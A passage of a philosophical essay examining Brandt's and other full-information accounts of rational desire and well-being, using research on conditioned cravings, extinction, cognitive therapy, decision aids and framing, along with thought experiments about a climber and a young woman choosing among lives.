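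Perhaps the craving lasted because people never quite gave up hope of chocolate. van den Akker, van den Broek and colleagues (2016), in *Violation of eating expectancies does not reduce conditioned desires for chocolate*, tested this explanation with 48 female students who liked chocolate. They showed the students two differently decorated jewellery boxes. In the first five trials with each box, one always contained a piece of chocolate and the other was always empty. After these trials, the women wanted chocolate more when they looked at the chocolate box. The experimenters then told half of them that neither box would contain chocolate from now on, and made them repeat this. Everyone then opened each box twelve more times and found nothing.

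The informed women's expectations collapsed almost immediately after the announcement (partial η² = 0.95). Partial η² runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in ratings an effect explains once other effects are set aside. But on the next trial, women in both groups still wanted chocolate more in front of the chocolate box than in front of the other one (partial η² = 0.27), and this difference did not shrink significantly more in the informed group. With only 24 women in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of the announcement on desire, so it may have missed a modest one.

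Opening empty boxes reduced the extra desire, but only slightly (partial η² = 0.06). By the twelfth trial, the extra desire was on the edge of statistical significance. It returned the next day and was still significant after twelve more empty boxes (partial η² = 0.23). A woman who judged her desire at the end of the first day would have thought it nearly gone, so Brandt's test needs a rule for when to measure the desire as well as one for when to stop rehearsing the facts.

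A defender of Brandt can fairly object that the experimenters chose the wrong fact. Learning that a box is empty gives nobody a reason to want chocolate less, since people can want what they know they won't get. But the experiment does undermine the idea that a learned desire depends on a belief and disappears when the belief does. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that the box may make people think of chocolate, which could be enough to make them want it. If so, learning that the box is empty doesn't remove the cause of the desire.

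The announcement also lowered the informed women's desire for chocolate in front of both boxes (partial η² = 0.31), an effect the experimenters had not been looking for. So a plain fact changed how much they wanted chocolate, but it did not change the part of the desire that they had learned in the laboratory.

Other results are mixed. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Field and Duka in which a similar announcement immediately eliminated smokers' learned craving for cigarettes, and they have no explanation for the difference. The review *Learned Overeating* concludes that desires to eat decline when food stops following the cue, but seldom disappear completely. Counterconditioning may work better, since it eliminated a learned craving for chocolate in an earlier experiment that van den Akker and colleagues cite. But this is little help to Brandt, because counterconditioning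 is the method most open to Piper's objection that Brandt confused conditioning with reasoning.

### When the old response comes back

The psychologist Mark Bouton has spent years studying what happens to a response after extinction. *SSCC TD* describes the design of an experiment he ran with Peck. Animals heard a tone with food 40 times in one setting, and later heard it 28 times without food, some in the same setting and others in a new one. When extinction takes place in a new setting, the old response to the tone tends to return once the animal goes back to the original setting. Psychologists call this renewal.

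*Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, a review by Bouton, Maren and McNally, concludes that extinction depends mainly on new learning and not much on erasing what an animal first learned. The new learning holds the response back, but mainly in the place where the animal acquired it. More recent papers also support this. The introduction to a 2025 paper, *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, lists findings of renewal, the return of an extinguished response when the context changes, in humans, rodents and pigeons, for both pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A 2026 review, *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, includes an experiment in which rats began to seek methamphetamine again when they returned to the place where they had taken it.

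A response can also come back with time alone, as the desire for chocolate did overnight. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 242 publications on this effect. Most researchers wait about a day before testing for it, and that delay may produce the strongest effects. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect size.

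Unlike the work above, a related set of experiments does involve thinking about facts. In *Generalization Versus Contextualization in Automatic Evaluation Revisited*, Gawronski, Hu and colleagues gave people good or bad information about a stranger against a coloured background, then the opposite kind against a different colour, and then measured their immediate reactions to the stranger. People tended to react in line with the later information when they saw the stranger against the second colour. Their reactions shifted back towards the original information against the first colour (average *d* = 0.249 across 30 studies and 3,142 people) and against a colour they had not seen before (*d* = 0.174 across 27 studies and 2,930 people).

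These are small effects on snap reactions, and the participants might have given a more balanced opinion if they had stopped to think. The estimates deserve some trust, however, because the researchers included every relevant study from their own groups, even those that were unpublished or had not worked.

Suppose the man rehearses the facts in his kitchen until he no longer craves condensed milk, but craves it again as soon as he visits the house where he grew up. His rehearsals suppressed the craving in his kitchen without removing it. Brandt could answer that his test concerns what the man wants while the facts are vividly before his mind, and that the man wasn't thinking about them in his old home. That is a good answer if going over the facts again makes the craving fade there too. If it doesn't, the verdict depends on where he runs the test, and Brandt's requirement of an appropriate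 time does not specify a place.

He could at least rehearse the facts in several places. In a 2026 experiment, *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, mice that underwent extinction in several settings showed less fear by the third session than mice that stayed in one. A study of fear in mice is weak evidence for advice about condensed milk, but the advice is easy to follow.

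### What cognitive therapy changes

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) looks much more like Brandt's procedure than any experiment with boxes or tones does. A patient and therapist identify a distorted belief, weigh it against the evidence and try to replace it with a more accurate one. If CBT relieves distress by correcting beliefs, that supports the idea that taking in the truth can change how people feel and what motivates them.

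Leder, in *Know Thyself?*, accepts that CBT works but doubts this explanation. In Aaron Beck's model, passing thoughts rest on deeper "core beliefs", which patients can find by asking what each thought means to them. In an example Leder takes from a training handbook, a woman feels depressed at home on a Saturday and thinks she should have a date. The therapist asks what it means not to have one, and then what that means, until she arrives at the thought that nobody loves her and she will always be alone. According to the model, a belief like this was causing her distress all along, and correcting it will help.

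Leder thinks it more likely that the questions led the patient to make up an explanation. People often know what they feel without knowing why, and when asked for a reason they tend to supply one that makes sense. A patient steeped in Freud might trace the same sadness to repressed anger about losing a parent's affection. Questionnaires about core beliefs can show that a patient identifies with a gloomy statement, but not that she already believed it or that it caused her distress.

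Leder also points out that therapies based on very different theories seem to work about equally well. By Leder's account, neither Grissom's 1996 analysis of 32 meta-analyses nor Luborsky and colleagues' 2002 analysis of 17 found statistically significant differences between the treatments. Beck replied that every successful therapy changes how patients think. Leder allows that this may be true, but a therapy can change how someone thinks without finding and correcting a particular belief she already held. CBT may instead give patients a more helpful way of understanding their feelings, whatever they believed before.

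The equal success of different therapies is weaker evidence against the standard explanation of CBT than it seems, because psychodynamic therapy could work without correcting beliefs while CBT works by correcting them. To test this, researchers would need to track beliefs and symptoms throughout treatment and see whether changes in belief precede and explain the improvement. Leder also relies partly on priming experiments, such as one in which pleasant smells made people more helpful, and other psychologists have failed to replicate several well-known priming results. Leder gives good reasons to doubt the standard explanation of CBT, but much less reason to accept any particular alternative.

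Even the doubt is a problem for Brandt, because if a story can help a patient by being coherent and useful, whether or not it is true, her recovery does not show that the facts changed her desires. If she starts wanting to see her friends again, Brandt would have to know whether the truth about her life revived that desire or any encouraging account would have.

### Hearing about dementia and seeing it

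Doctors have tested the effect of vividness more directly. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial with 200 people aged 65 or over from primary care clinics in the Boston area. All of them heard a spoken description of advanced dementia. The researchers randomly assigned 94 to also watch a two-minute video of a woman with the disease who could not respond to her daughters and needed someone to feed her. Everyone then said what kind of care they would want if they had advanced dementia.

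Of those who only heard the description, 64% chose comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms and not to prolong life, compared with 86% of those who also saw the video. In the first group 14% wanted doctors to prolong their lives by every available means, and in the second 4% did. Six weeks later the researchers interviewed 89% of each group again. By then 29% of the first group had changed their minds, compared with 6% of the second.

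Two minutes of film changed the result by 22 percentage points among people who had all heard the same description, and the viewers' choices were also more stable. This is good evidence that how people take in a fact matters, as well as whether they know it. But vividness may not be the only cause, because a film contains details that no description covers, such as the look on a face or how long a meal takes, and some viewers may have learned more from it. The researchers also had to pick one patient and a few scenes, and a different patient or other scenes might have affected viewers differently.

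For Brandt's purposes, the larger difficulty is that people mostly want medical treatments as a means to something else. Take a man who wants to go on talking to his grandchildren. Before seeing the video, he may think of resuscitation as a way to have more time with them. Afterwards, he realises that with advanced dementia he could be alive and unable to talk to anyone, so he chooses comfort care. What he wanted for its own sake hasn't changed. Another viewer might choose comfort care because she has come to care less about staying alive, but her recorded answer would be the same as his.

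The much larger body of trials on patient decision aids has the same limitation. These aids are booklets, videos and websites that explain the options for a treatment or screening test and help people work out what matters to them. In a Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and made people nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. In the 21 trials that measured it, people with a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their own values.

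That last measure assesses whether a person's choice fits her values. A decision aid does well if it helps a woman who cares most about avoiding surgery to find a treatment without it. If the facts made her care less about avoiding surgery, the measure would compare her choice with her new values and would not detect the change. The trials are strong evidence that information helps people choose means to their ends, but they provide little evidence about whether it changes those ends.

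To test Brandt's assumption directly, researchers would have to start with people who want something for its own sake, and check this with his test for intrinsic desires. One group would repeatedly and vividly rehearse facts about what they want, and another would spend just as long on equally tedious facts about something else, so that both groups were equally bored. The researchers would measure the desire in both groups some weeks later, in a different place.

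## Choosing which facts to use and how to present them

Anyone running that experiment would have to decide which facts to go over, which words or pictures to use, in what order, and how many times to repeat them. Brandt's definition leaves most of these choices open, and much depends on them. For example, a climber might want to go up a certain ridge in winter for its own sake. She would still want to if she could never tell anyone and it did nothing for her health.

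### Available facts or all the facts

A mountaineer wants to climb a ridge in winter, and much of the appeal for her is that every guidebook and archive indicates nobody has done it. A shepherd climbed it in January 1911 but told no one. Brandt's test uses only available information, so it requires her to rehearse the thought that the ridge is unclimbed in winter, and her desire may pass because of that thought. If the test used every fact, her desire might fail.

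Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, objects to Brandt's restriction to available information because such information can be false. In some cases, false information may be the only information that would move a person, so what she ought to do could depend entirely on false beliefs. Kelley also points out that people could improve their chances of being fully rational, in Brandt's sense, by halting research, since they would have less information to get through.

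The complaint about halting research is weaker than it seems. A jury would also find it easier to consider all the evidence if the police stopped collecting it, but nobody concludes that juries should rely on something other than evidence. Still, we would think the jury had lost something, because it wants to find out who committed the crime. The climber likewise wants to know about the ridge, and she cares what the archives contain only as a guide to that. Kelley grants that people can rationally believe falsehoods and act on them, but thinks that someone who asks what she ought to do, all things considered, is asking for more than this kind of rationality.

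Using every fact causes a different problem. Nobody could consider everything, so a conditional that begins "if she considered everything" has an impossible first half, and Kelley suspects that such conditionals may be neither true nor false. This is a criticism of Railton, whose informed person A+ has full information, and of the philosopher David Falk. Kelley's own definition requires only enough facts. Slightly simplified, it is:

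*S ought to do A if and only if S would choose to do A after adequately considering enough facts about it that adequately considering any more would not change the choice.*

To consider facts adequately, a person deciding whether to act has to represent them, draw valid conclusions from them and attend to them. She has not finished as long as another valid inference, or more time spent on some fact, would change her choice. A few facts may be enough, and she may need none if she already wants to act and nothing she could learn would stop her.

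Kelley puts no limit on the kind of fact that can count. If an all-powerful being punished extramarital sex with eternal torment, that fact would count for someone deciding whether to have an affair, however hard it was to verify. Some truths about what a person ought to do might therefore be impossible for anyone to know.

Kelley's definition is hard to use when making a decision. The climber cannot tell whether she has considered enough facts, because that depends on how she would respond to facts she has never come across, such as the one about the shepherd. Brandt's restriction at least gives her a pile of documents she could read before the winter. But Kelley's definition better explains how she could read them all carefully and still make a mistake.

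### Which facts are relevant

No one could rehearse all the available facts, so Brandt limited the test to relevant ones. He had to define relevance without using value words, and he counted a fact as relevant if dwelling on it would affect the desire.

A fact can affect a desire without having much bearing on whether to keep it. Suppose a man loves long dinners with his friends, but whenever he looks forward to one, he makes himself picture, accurately and in detail, the chewed food going down everyone's throats. Before long he would rather eat alone. What he pictured was true, available and about the dinners, and it changed his desire through its content, as reciting the multiplication table would not have done. Under Brandt's rule it was therefore relevant and his love of these dinners was irrational, though it seems more natural to say that he has put himself off something good.

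The rule can also leave out facts that bear on a desire. Another man wants a rival to suffer, and wants this for its own sake. He learns that the suffering would last ten years, not the ten days he had supposed, but his desire stays the same however long he thinks about this. Under Brandt's rule, the length of the suffering is therefore irrelevant to his desire, although it is hard to think of a more informative fact about what he wants.

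In both cases causal influence is a proxy for something else, and Brandt cannot easily say what. If the facts helped people to recognise desires that were already rational, as on the elite interpretation in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he could say that the man who thinks about chewing is distracting himself from what is good about his dinners. But that explanation needs an independent standard, which Brandt had given up.

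Sennett similarly complains that Brandt considers how the facts affect a person's desire but never whether they should affect it that way. Sennett asks whether it should matter how similar facts affect similar desires in other people, and notes that Brandt does not consider this.

One possible repair is to count a fact as relevant only if it would affect most people who had the desire. This would exclude purely personal associations. If a man goes off cycling because bicycle bells remind him of a hated school, the sound of the bells would not count, since it does not put other cyclists off. But the repair would not exclude the chewing, which would put off nearly everyone.

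Admitting only facts about the thing wanted does not help either. The chewing is one of those facts, and the restriction would exclude facts about how a desire began. Brandt relied on such facts when he discussed cravings and fears that go back to childhood.

Kelley thinks a fact's influence on desire is enough to make it a good reason. On this account, a good reason for wanting something is any fact that belongs to one of the smallest sets of facts that would settle the person's response to it. Kelley hesitates only over influences that bypass thought. An object might emit rays that rewired the nervous system of anyone nearby and made them want it, but this would not obviously make the object valuable. This exception does not cover the dinner guest, because he lost his pleasure by thinking.

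Kelley's requirement that no further facts would change the result gives him some protection. If he also pictured the conversation, the jokes and how seldom he has noticed anyone chewing, his pleasure might come back. Perhaps his mistake was to rehearse one fact forty times and the others not at all. This diagnosis is promising, but it needs a standard for how much attention each fact should get, and the relevance rule does not contain one.

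People can also leave facts out on purpose, as long as they remember that this changes the question. Kelley suggests that whether a thing is beautiful may depend on how people would respond to the perceptible features of its form, and that whether an act is morally required may depend on how they would respond to facts unconnected with anyone's own advantage. If the climber considers only the shape of the ridge and the quality of the rock, she can learn whether the climb appeals to her as a climb. She can't conclude that she should go, because she has left out, among other things, the volunteers who would have to rescue her if something went wrong.

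### Words, pictures and experience

Even with a list of facts, the climber has to decide how to present them to herself. The temperature in the hut where she would sleep falls to about minus 20. She could read the number, which might not move her, or look at a photograph of frostbitten fingers, which might horrify her. She could also spend an hour in a cold store, which might cheer her up because she finds that she can stand the cold in good clothes.

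Velleman (1988) argues in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that differences like these leave Brandt's definition incomplete. A fact can affect a person's desires only if she represents it to herself in some way, and different representations of the same fact may move her differently. So there may be no single answer to what she would want in light of the temperature, only what she would want after reading the number or after seeing the fingers. Brandt's test therefore gives no result until someone chooses a representation.

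Velleman denies that the phrase "ideally vivid" determines which presentation to use. All three presentations can meet the conditions for vividness in the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. We could tell her to use whichever is *most* vivid, but there is no obvious scale for comparing them. A sharp photograph is more vivid than a blurred one, but it is strange to ask whether it is more vivid than an hour in the cold. If "ideally" means "in the way that gives the facts their proper influence", then choosing a presentation requires the value judgment that Brandt had to keep out.

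Someone might reply that the three presentations convey different facts. The number gives the temperature, the photograph shows what it can do to a hand, and she learns in the cold store how it feels. On this view, she should take in all of them, and the disagreement only showed that she was missing information. That is plausible for many cases, including the film about dementia, which showed viewers things that the spoken description left out.

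It is less plausible that people choose differently because they have different information when the two presentations they read are logically equivalent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the first. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the second. Both groups had the same information about the outcomes.

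The participants were giving quick answers to a policy puzzle, so we can learn little from them about anyone's intrinsic desires after long reflection. Brandt could add that no one in the experiment had imagined the 600 people vividly, and that the difference might disappear if they did. It has disappeared in some later versions, in which the experimenters explained why saving some people meant losing the others. But a participant imagining the first programme vividly would have to start with either 200 people going home or 400 funerals.

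Picturing outcomes vividly also favours particular cases over probabilities. Suppose the climb kills one climber in a thousand. Our climber can picture a death on the ridge in great detail, and she can picture a safe return, but she can't vividly picture "one in a thousand". If she follows Brandt's advice to represent outcomes equally, she will give the death and the safe return the same time and detail, though the safe return is 999 times as likely. To keep the proportions right, she would have to picture 999 safe returns for each death, and her attention would soon fade.

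She must also decide whether to imagine the ridge by itself or next to something else. People often rank two things differently when they see them together than when they see them one at a time. The ridge may look magnificent until she puts its photograph beside one of the Matterhorn. Comparing two whole lives this way would be even harder.

Don Loeb, a critic of full-information theories, argues that these problems remain even if the person is given every fact there is, as in Railton's account. She still has to receive the information in some manner, what she ends up wanting may depend on that manner, and nothing in the idea of full information determines which manner is correct.

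Loeb's wider challenge, which the MIT OpenCourseWare notes outline, is that a full-information theory can respect the person's own desires or the value of being well informed, but not both. The climber's photographs and cold stores illustrate the difficulty. Presentations that she can absorb must leave out much that bears on her good. If we instead choose presentations suited to a mind that can absorb everything, we learn how that mind would respond, and she has less reason to regard the response as hers.

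### The order of the facts

In this case, the facts and their presentations stay the same, and only the order varies. The climber's desire starts at a strength of 60, and she will count it as surviving if it ends at 50 or more. Fact A is how the cold and tiredness feel after two days. It makes everything about the climb less attractive, so it halves her desire, whatever its strength. Fact B is what dawn looks like from the top. It gives her something new to want, so it adds 30.

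*A then B: 60 → 30 → 60*

*B then A: 60 → 90 → 45*

Her desire survives if she thinks of the cold first and the dawn last, but not if she thinks of them in the reverse order, even though she considers each fact once either way.

The order matters here because one fact reduces her desire by a proportion and the other adds a fixed amount. If the dawn had raised her desire by half, she would have finished at 45 in either order. Psychologists would have to find out whether order matters with real facts, and the answer could vary from desire to desire.

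It is natural to suggest that she should keep going over both facts until the order stops mattering. If *x* is her desire before a round, then after the round it is:

*A then B: x/2 + 30*

*B then A: (x + 30)/2*

| Rounds | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 60 | 31.9 |
| Limit | 60 | 30 |

The gap grows until, in the long run, her desire alternates between about 60 just after she has thought of the dawn and about 30 just after she has thought of the cold. Her threshold is 50, so the verdict depends on which thought she stops at.

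How many times she goes over each fact also changes the result. If she goes over the cold twice and then the dawn once, she ends at 45 and the desire fails, although the dawn came last. If she goes over the dawn twice and then the cold once, she ends at 60 and the desire survives. Both results are the opposite of those she got by considering each fact once.

She could average the values, but she would first have to decide which runs to include. The two single rounds average 52.5, which is enough, while the two long-run values average 45, which is too low.

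Kelley says that consideration is incomplete as long as spending more time on a fact would change the person's choice. Suppose the climber will go only when her desire is at least 50. When it is at 60, thinking about the cold again would make her stay at home, and when it is at 30, thinking about the dawn again would make her go. She can therefore never complete her consideration, so considering the facts adequately is as impossible for her as considering everything. Kelley objected to Railton's and Falk's accounts because considering everything is impossible.

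### When the runs disagree

A cautious reply is to count only verdicts that are the same in every acceptable run. The climber then gets no verdict on whether her desire reaches 50, but it would pass in every run in the table if the required strength were only 25. And if a summer ascent attracted her more than a winter one in every run, she could trust that ranking even though the strengths varied from run to run.

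This reply does not fit well with Brandt's insistence that every desire is either rational or irrational. Sennett observes that the 1969–70 address gives a substantive definition only of "irrational", and "rational" just means "not irrational". If a desire is irrational only when it fails every run, the climber's desire is rational. On the 1979 definition, a desire must survive the procedure to be rational. If that means surviving every run, her desire is not rational, so with only two categories it must be irrational. Requiring agreement across runs therefore means accepting a third category, for desires that the test does not classify.

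The reply also depends on which runs count as "acceptable". If the climber thought about the cold all week and never about the dawn, her desire would fall almost to zero, and most people would refuse to count that run. They would probably call it lopsided, which assumes some view of how much attention the dawn deserves. Each run added to the acceptable list can only remove agreement, so a long list leaves few verdicts, while a short one yields more but needs more defense. Either way, the reply gives the least help to people whose desires depend on how they look at things, and they are the people most likely to want a test.

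A more hopeful reply is that the disagreement comes from knowing too little, and that well-informed runs would converge. The example gives this some support. Another climber who started at 100 and went over the same two facts in the same order would end up close to the first, because each round halves the difference between them. So repetition can remove the effect of how much a person happened to want something at the start, but not the effect of which fact she considers last.

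Under Kelley's definition, convergence would require that the order in which someone considers the facts make no difference. Suppose one set of facts would settle the climber on going, so firmly that no further facts could change her mind, and another set would settle her just as firmly on staying. If she added the second set to the first, she would still go, and if she added the first to the second, she would still stay. But she would have considered the same facts in both cases. So she could reach opposite settled answers if the order of the facts mattered, but not if only the facts themselves did.

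For most desires, the order in which a person considers the facts may matter only a little once she has considered enough of them. The climber can't check whether this is true of her own desire, because after thinking about the cold and then the dawn, she can't forget them and start again in the reverse order. She also has to decide before the snow melts. Researchers could assign different orders to different groups of people and compare the averages, which would show how common the problem is but not whether it affects her.

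Even if every run ended in the same place, boredom might be the cause, and then she would learn nothing about the ridge from the agreement.

The last reply is that some vagueness is harmless. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, a test without a sharp boundary could correctly identify many desires that would clearly survive the facts and many that clearly would not. This fairly answers anyone who demands that Brandt specify an exact number of rehearsals.

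The climber's case differs from that of a man with a receding hairline. Two people who disagree about whether he is bald can agree on roughly how many hairs he has, and can see that he is close to the line. Reasonable ways of counting his hairs would not give very different totals. But two ways of running Brandt's test can leave the climber at 60 and at 30, each a fair distance from the threshold. Her case is more like asking which of two cities is bigger when one has more people and the other covers more ground. We easily resolve that by saying which kind of size we mean. She could similarly say that she would want to go after thinking of the dawn last, and would not after thinking of the cold last. That would be accurate, but it would bring her no closer to an answer.

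She could settle the matter by choosing a rule for running the test, such as always considering the worst last, and sticking to it. But that rule is one more preference, and she may be as unsure of it as she is of the climb. If we ask which rule she *would* choose if she were better informed, we have to pick an order for informing her about that too. Asking her afterwards whether she ran the test the right way will not help either, because if she finishes with the dawn and goes up the ridge, she will probably think that the dawn was the right thing to finish with.

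## Whether one mind can compare every possible life

The climber had to judge only one ridge, and she could have gone to see it from the bottom. Full-information accounts usually require a person's informed self to compare all the lives open to her, nearly all of which she will never lead.

Ruth, a hypothetical twenty-year-old, could become a nun in an enclosed convent, a violinist in an orchestra or a farmer with four children. On Railton's account, the best of these lives for her is the one that her fully informed self, called A+, would want her to pursue.

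### What a description leaves out

The informed Ruth could know the convent's timetable, its diet and how many novices leave in the first year, and still not know enough to choose. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes this point with the example of someone choosing between two films. She needs to know how each would affect her, and only a person who had seen them would know that.

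The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known example of this gap. A scientist called Mary learns every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Philosophers dispute whether she gains a new fact or only a new ability, but either way she lacked something she would have wanted when deciding whether to paint her bedroom red.

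Suppose Ruth wants to be a nun because she imagines peace and quiet, but the convent is noisy, busy and short of money. As Sobel puts it, a desire like hers is in a sense for the option as she falsely imagines it, rather than as it is. Sobel thinks a full-information account loses its best reason for preferring informed desires to actual ones if it cannot supply the forecast that Sidgwick asked for.

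So the informed Ruth needs to know what each life is like from the inside. In his 1994 article, Sobel considered the ways she might find out and argued that none of them works.

### Reports, and lives in series

Ruth might read reports from people who had led each life. But some experiences teach things that nobody can explain to someone who has not had them. The reports would also be hard to compare. The nun writes that her life has been full of grace, and the violinist writes that hers has been thrilling. To choose between them, Ruth has to decide how much grace is worth how much excitement, and she has known little of either. Asking both women to rate their lives out of ten would help only if they used the same standard, and two people who have cared about such different things probably would not.

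She might instead live all the lives herself, one after another, remembering each as she went on to the next. Sobel uses a first kiss to show what goes wrong. Someone may have several people she could kiss first, but once she has kissed one of them, she can no longer find out what a first kiss with another would have been like.

Whole lives can have the same feature. If Ruth enters the convent after forty years in an orchestra, she will remember the applause. Whether she misses it or is glad to be rid of it, she will learn what the convent is like for a retired violinist, which is not the life she was considering at twenty. She could live her three lives in six orders, and in each order only the first life would be the one she would really have led. The difficulty is worst for lives that depend on not knowing the alternatives, such as the life of someone who is content never having left the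 valley where she was born.

Many experiences depend little on what a person has lived through before. Bread tastes much the same to a former violinist as to anyone else, and a bad back hurts as much. Sobel's argument requires only that some lives, like first kisses, feel different to someone who has already experienced others, but the more such lives there are, the more it weakens full-information accounts. It would give little reason to doubt that someone could compare two jobs in the same office.

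### Forgetting in between

Sobel described a careful way to find out which ice cream somebody likes best. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours, is equally hungry each time and tries them in varying orders. The equivalent test for lives uses amnesia. Suppose Ruth lives as a nun until she dies, forgets that life, lives as a violinist, forgets that too, and then lives as a farmer. She experiences each life as freshly as if it were her only one. At the end, all her memories return and she says which life was best.

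The ice-cream taster keeps the same tastes throughout, so she can judge every flavour from one point of view. Ruth has had three points of view: the nun thought the orchestra vain, the violinist would have found the convent stifling, and the farmer wondered how either of them could bear to have no children. When her memories of all three lives return, Ruth is in effect a fourth person, and Sobel doubted that she could weigh the lives fairly. Suddenly remembering a life of faith, along with two lives spent without it, is very different from living that life while believing the prayers.

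She could set aside her current reaction and rely on what she thought of each life while living it. But then she has three verdicts, each formed without knowing the other lives, and no neutral judge to decide between them.

Sobel found that even without the amnesia, one person's informed selves may disagree. A person's outlook changes with age, so an informed version of Ruth at twenty may want something different from an informed version of Ruth at fifty. Choosing one age seems arbitrary. Perhaps full information would lead Ruth to want the same thing at every age, but that would need an argument.

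Sobel also thought that the process might drive Ruth mad. This is the least worrying of his objections, since an account that can stipulate that she knows everything can presumably also stipulate that she stays sane. But a mind that could recover the memories of hundreds of lifetimes in one morning and remain calm may not be enough like Ruth's for its preferences to be much evidence of what is good for her.

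### A judge with no character of her own

In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that the ideal adviser may be impossible in principle, no matter how the adviser gets her information. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same name, explains the argument by returning to the example of ice cream. Someone who eats liquorice ice cream ends up with the same tastes she would have had if she had chosen peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy for other people and a life of being obtuse about their feelings is also choosing which of her own sensibilities to develop and which to stifle.

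An obtuse man tells his friends their faults over dinner and goes home pleased with the evening. His life is easy partly because he does not see them wince. An adviser who notices the wincing will not feel that ease, and one who does not notice cannot appreciate what a sympathetic person's life offers. To appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change her character completely as she moved between them. Rosati doubts that such a being would have any personality of its own from which to prefer one life.

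The defender of full information therefore faces a dilemma. An adviser who keeps some fixed traits will misjudge the lives those traits prevent her from appreciating, while an adviser who keeps none can appreciate every life but has no basis for preferring one to another.

Mill's competent judges face the same choice. Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates "knows both sides". But Socrates may never have been a satisfied fool, or may have been one too long ago to remember what it was like.

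Shemmer summarises Sobel and Rosati's shared objection as the claim that a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view simultaneously, and accepts that it succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated. Put this way, the objection seems to demand too much of comparison, since we easily compare chocolate and strawberry from memory without tasting both at once. Rosati's argument is better understood as a doubt about memory. A sympathetic woman winces when she remembers the evenings she spent insulting her friends, so she does not remember them as she experienced them at the time.

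Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. In ordinary life, people who leave convents, emigrate or retire from armies compare their old lives with their new ones without seeming to lose their personalities. If a former nun now plays in an orchestra and says that the convent suited her better, we take her seriously. But someone who left an orchestra for a convent might just as sincerely say that the orchestra suited her better. These cases are good evidence that a person can compare two very different lives, but much weaker evidence that her answer would not depend on how she came to know them.

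We could also easily avoid this problem by asking the adviser only which life *felt* better. She would need an accurate memory to answer, but her personality would hardly matter. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, could accept this, but a full-information theorist can't. The answer would depend only on how pleasant Ruth's life would be, and no longer on what Ruth would want.

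### Imagining a life without living it

Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. His account therefore does not require anyone to live all these lives. Sobel reports that Lewis supported the appeal to imagination by observing that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we often try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the resulting desire more than our original one.

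Lewis also thought that when people learn what an experience is like, they gain abilities such as imagining the experience, remembering it and recognising it if it comes again. Having the experience is the only practical way to get these abilities, but he allowed that very precise brain surgery, far beyond anything now possible, might in principle produce the same change.

If Lewis is right, the informed Ruth could know what a first kiss with each of several people would be like before she had kissed anyone. No kiss could spoil another, because she would not have had any of them. This is a good reply to the argument about living lives in series, and it makes the amnesia unnecessary.

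It does less to answer Rosati. To imagine the convent fully, Ruth has to imagine loving God as the nun does. If the imagined love doesn't move her, her forecast seems to lack its emotional part. If it moves her as much as it moves the nun, she is well on the way to becoming a nun herself. A defender of Lewis can look for a case in between. An actor may understand jealousy from the inside, well enough to move an audience, without becoming suspicious of his own wife. Ruth might understand devotion in the same way and then decide, as herself, whether she wants to be devout.

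Heroin addiction gives us a reason to prefer this more detached kind of imagination. An addict knows better than anyone else what heroin is like, and may want it more than anything. Few people would count the strength of that craving as evidence that heroin would be good for Ruth. So we don't always choose a life better by being moved exactly as we would be if we were already living it.

The drawback is that Ruth would then judge every life by the values she holds at twenty. One attraction of the convent may be that it would give her better values, but she would have to recognise them as better before she had them. We would like imagining a life of devotion to influence her more than imagining a life of addiction. But a rule requiring this would have to specify which changes in her values are for the better, and a full-information account was supposed to derive that from her desires.

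### Settling for less information

Another reply is to require less knowledge. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the informed person knows all there is to know about her options. We could instead require her to know all that she is *capable* of knowing. She would then not need to be a chameleon, since a person is not capable of appreciating every life. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an account, because Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

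Norlin regards the difference as a detail within a family of similar views. He thinks it matters more whether we expect informed people to agree about what is good or expect the answer to vary from person to person. Either position is compatible with full or limited information.

The limited version avoids the incoherence, but "all that she is capable of knowing" may not describe a single body of knowledge. Ruth can learn what it is like to enter the convent at twenty or what it is like to join the orchestra at twenty, but she cannot learn both at first hand. The result may then depend on where she starts, as with the climber's two facts.

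We could limit the adviser further, to what she can learn without becoming a different sort of person. She might spend a fortnight in the convent's guest house, play for a season as a substitute in the orchestra and help with the lambing. The idea of such an adviser is coherent, and Ruth would be wise to listen to her. It is much less clear that the adviser's preference could *make* a life good for Ruth, because after only a fortnight she could easily be wrong about what the convent would be like after twenty years.

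### Estimating instead of defining

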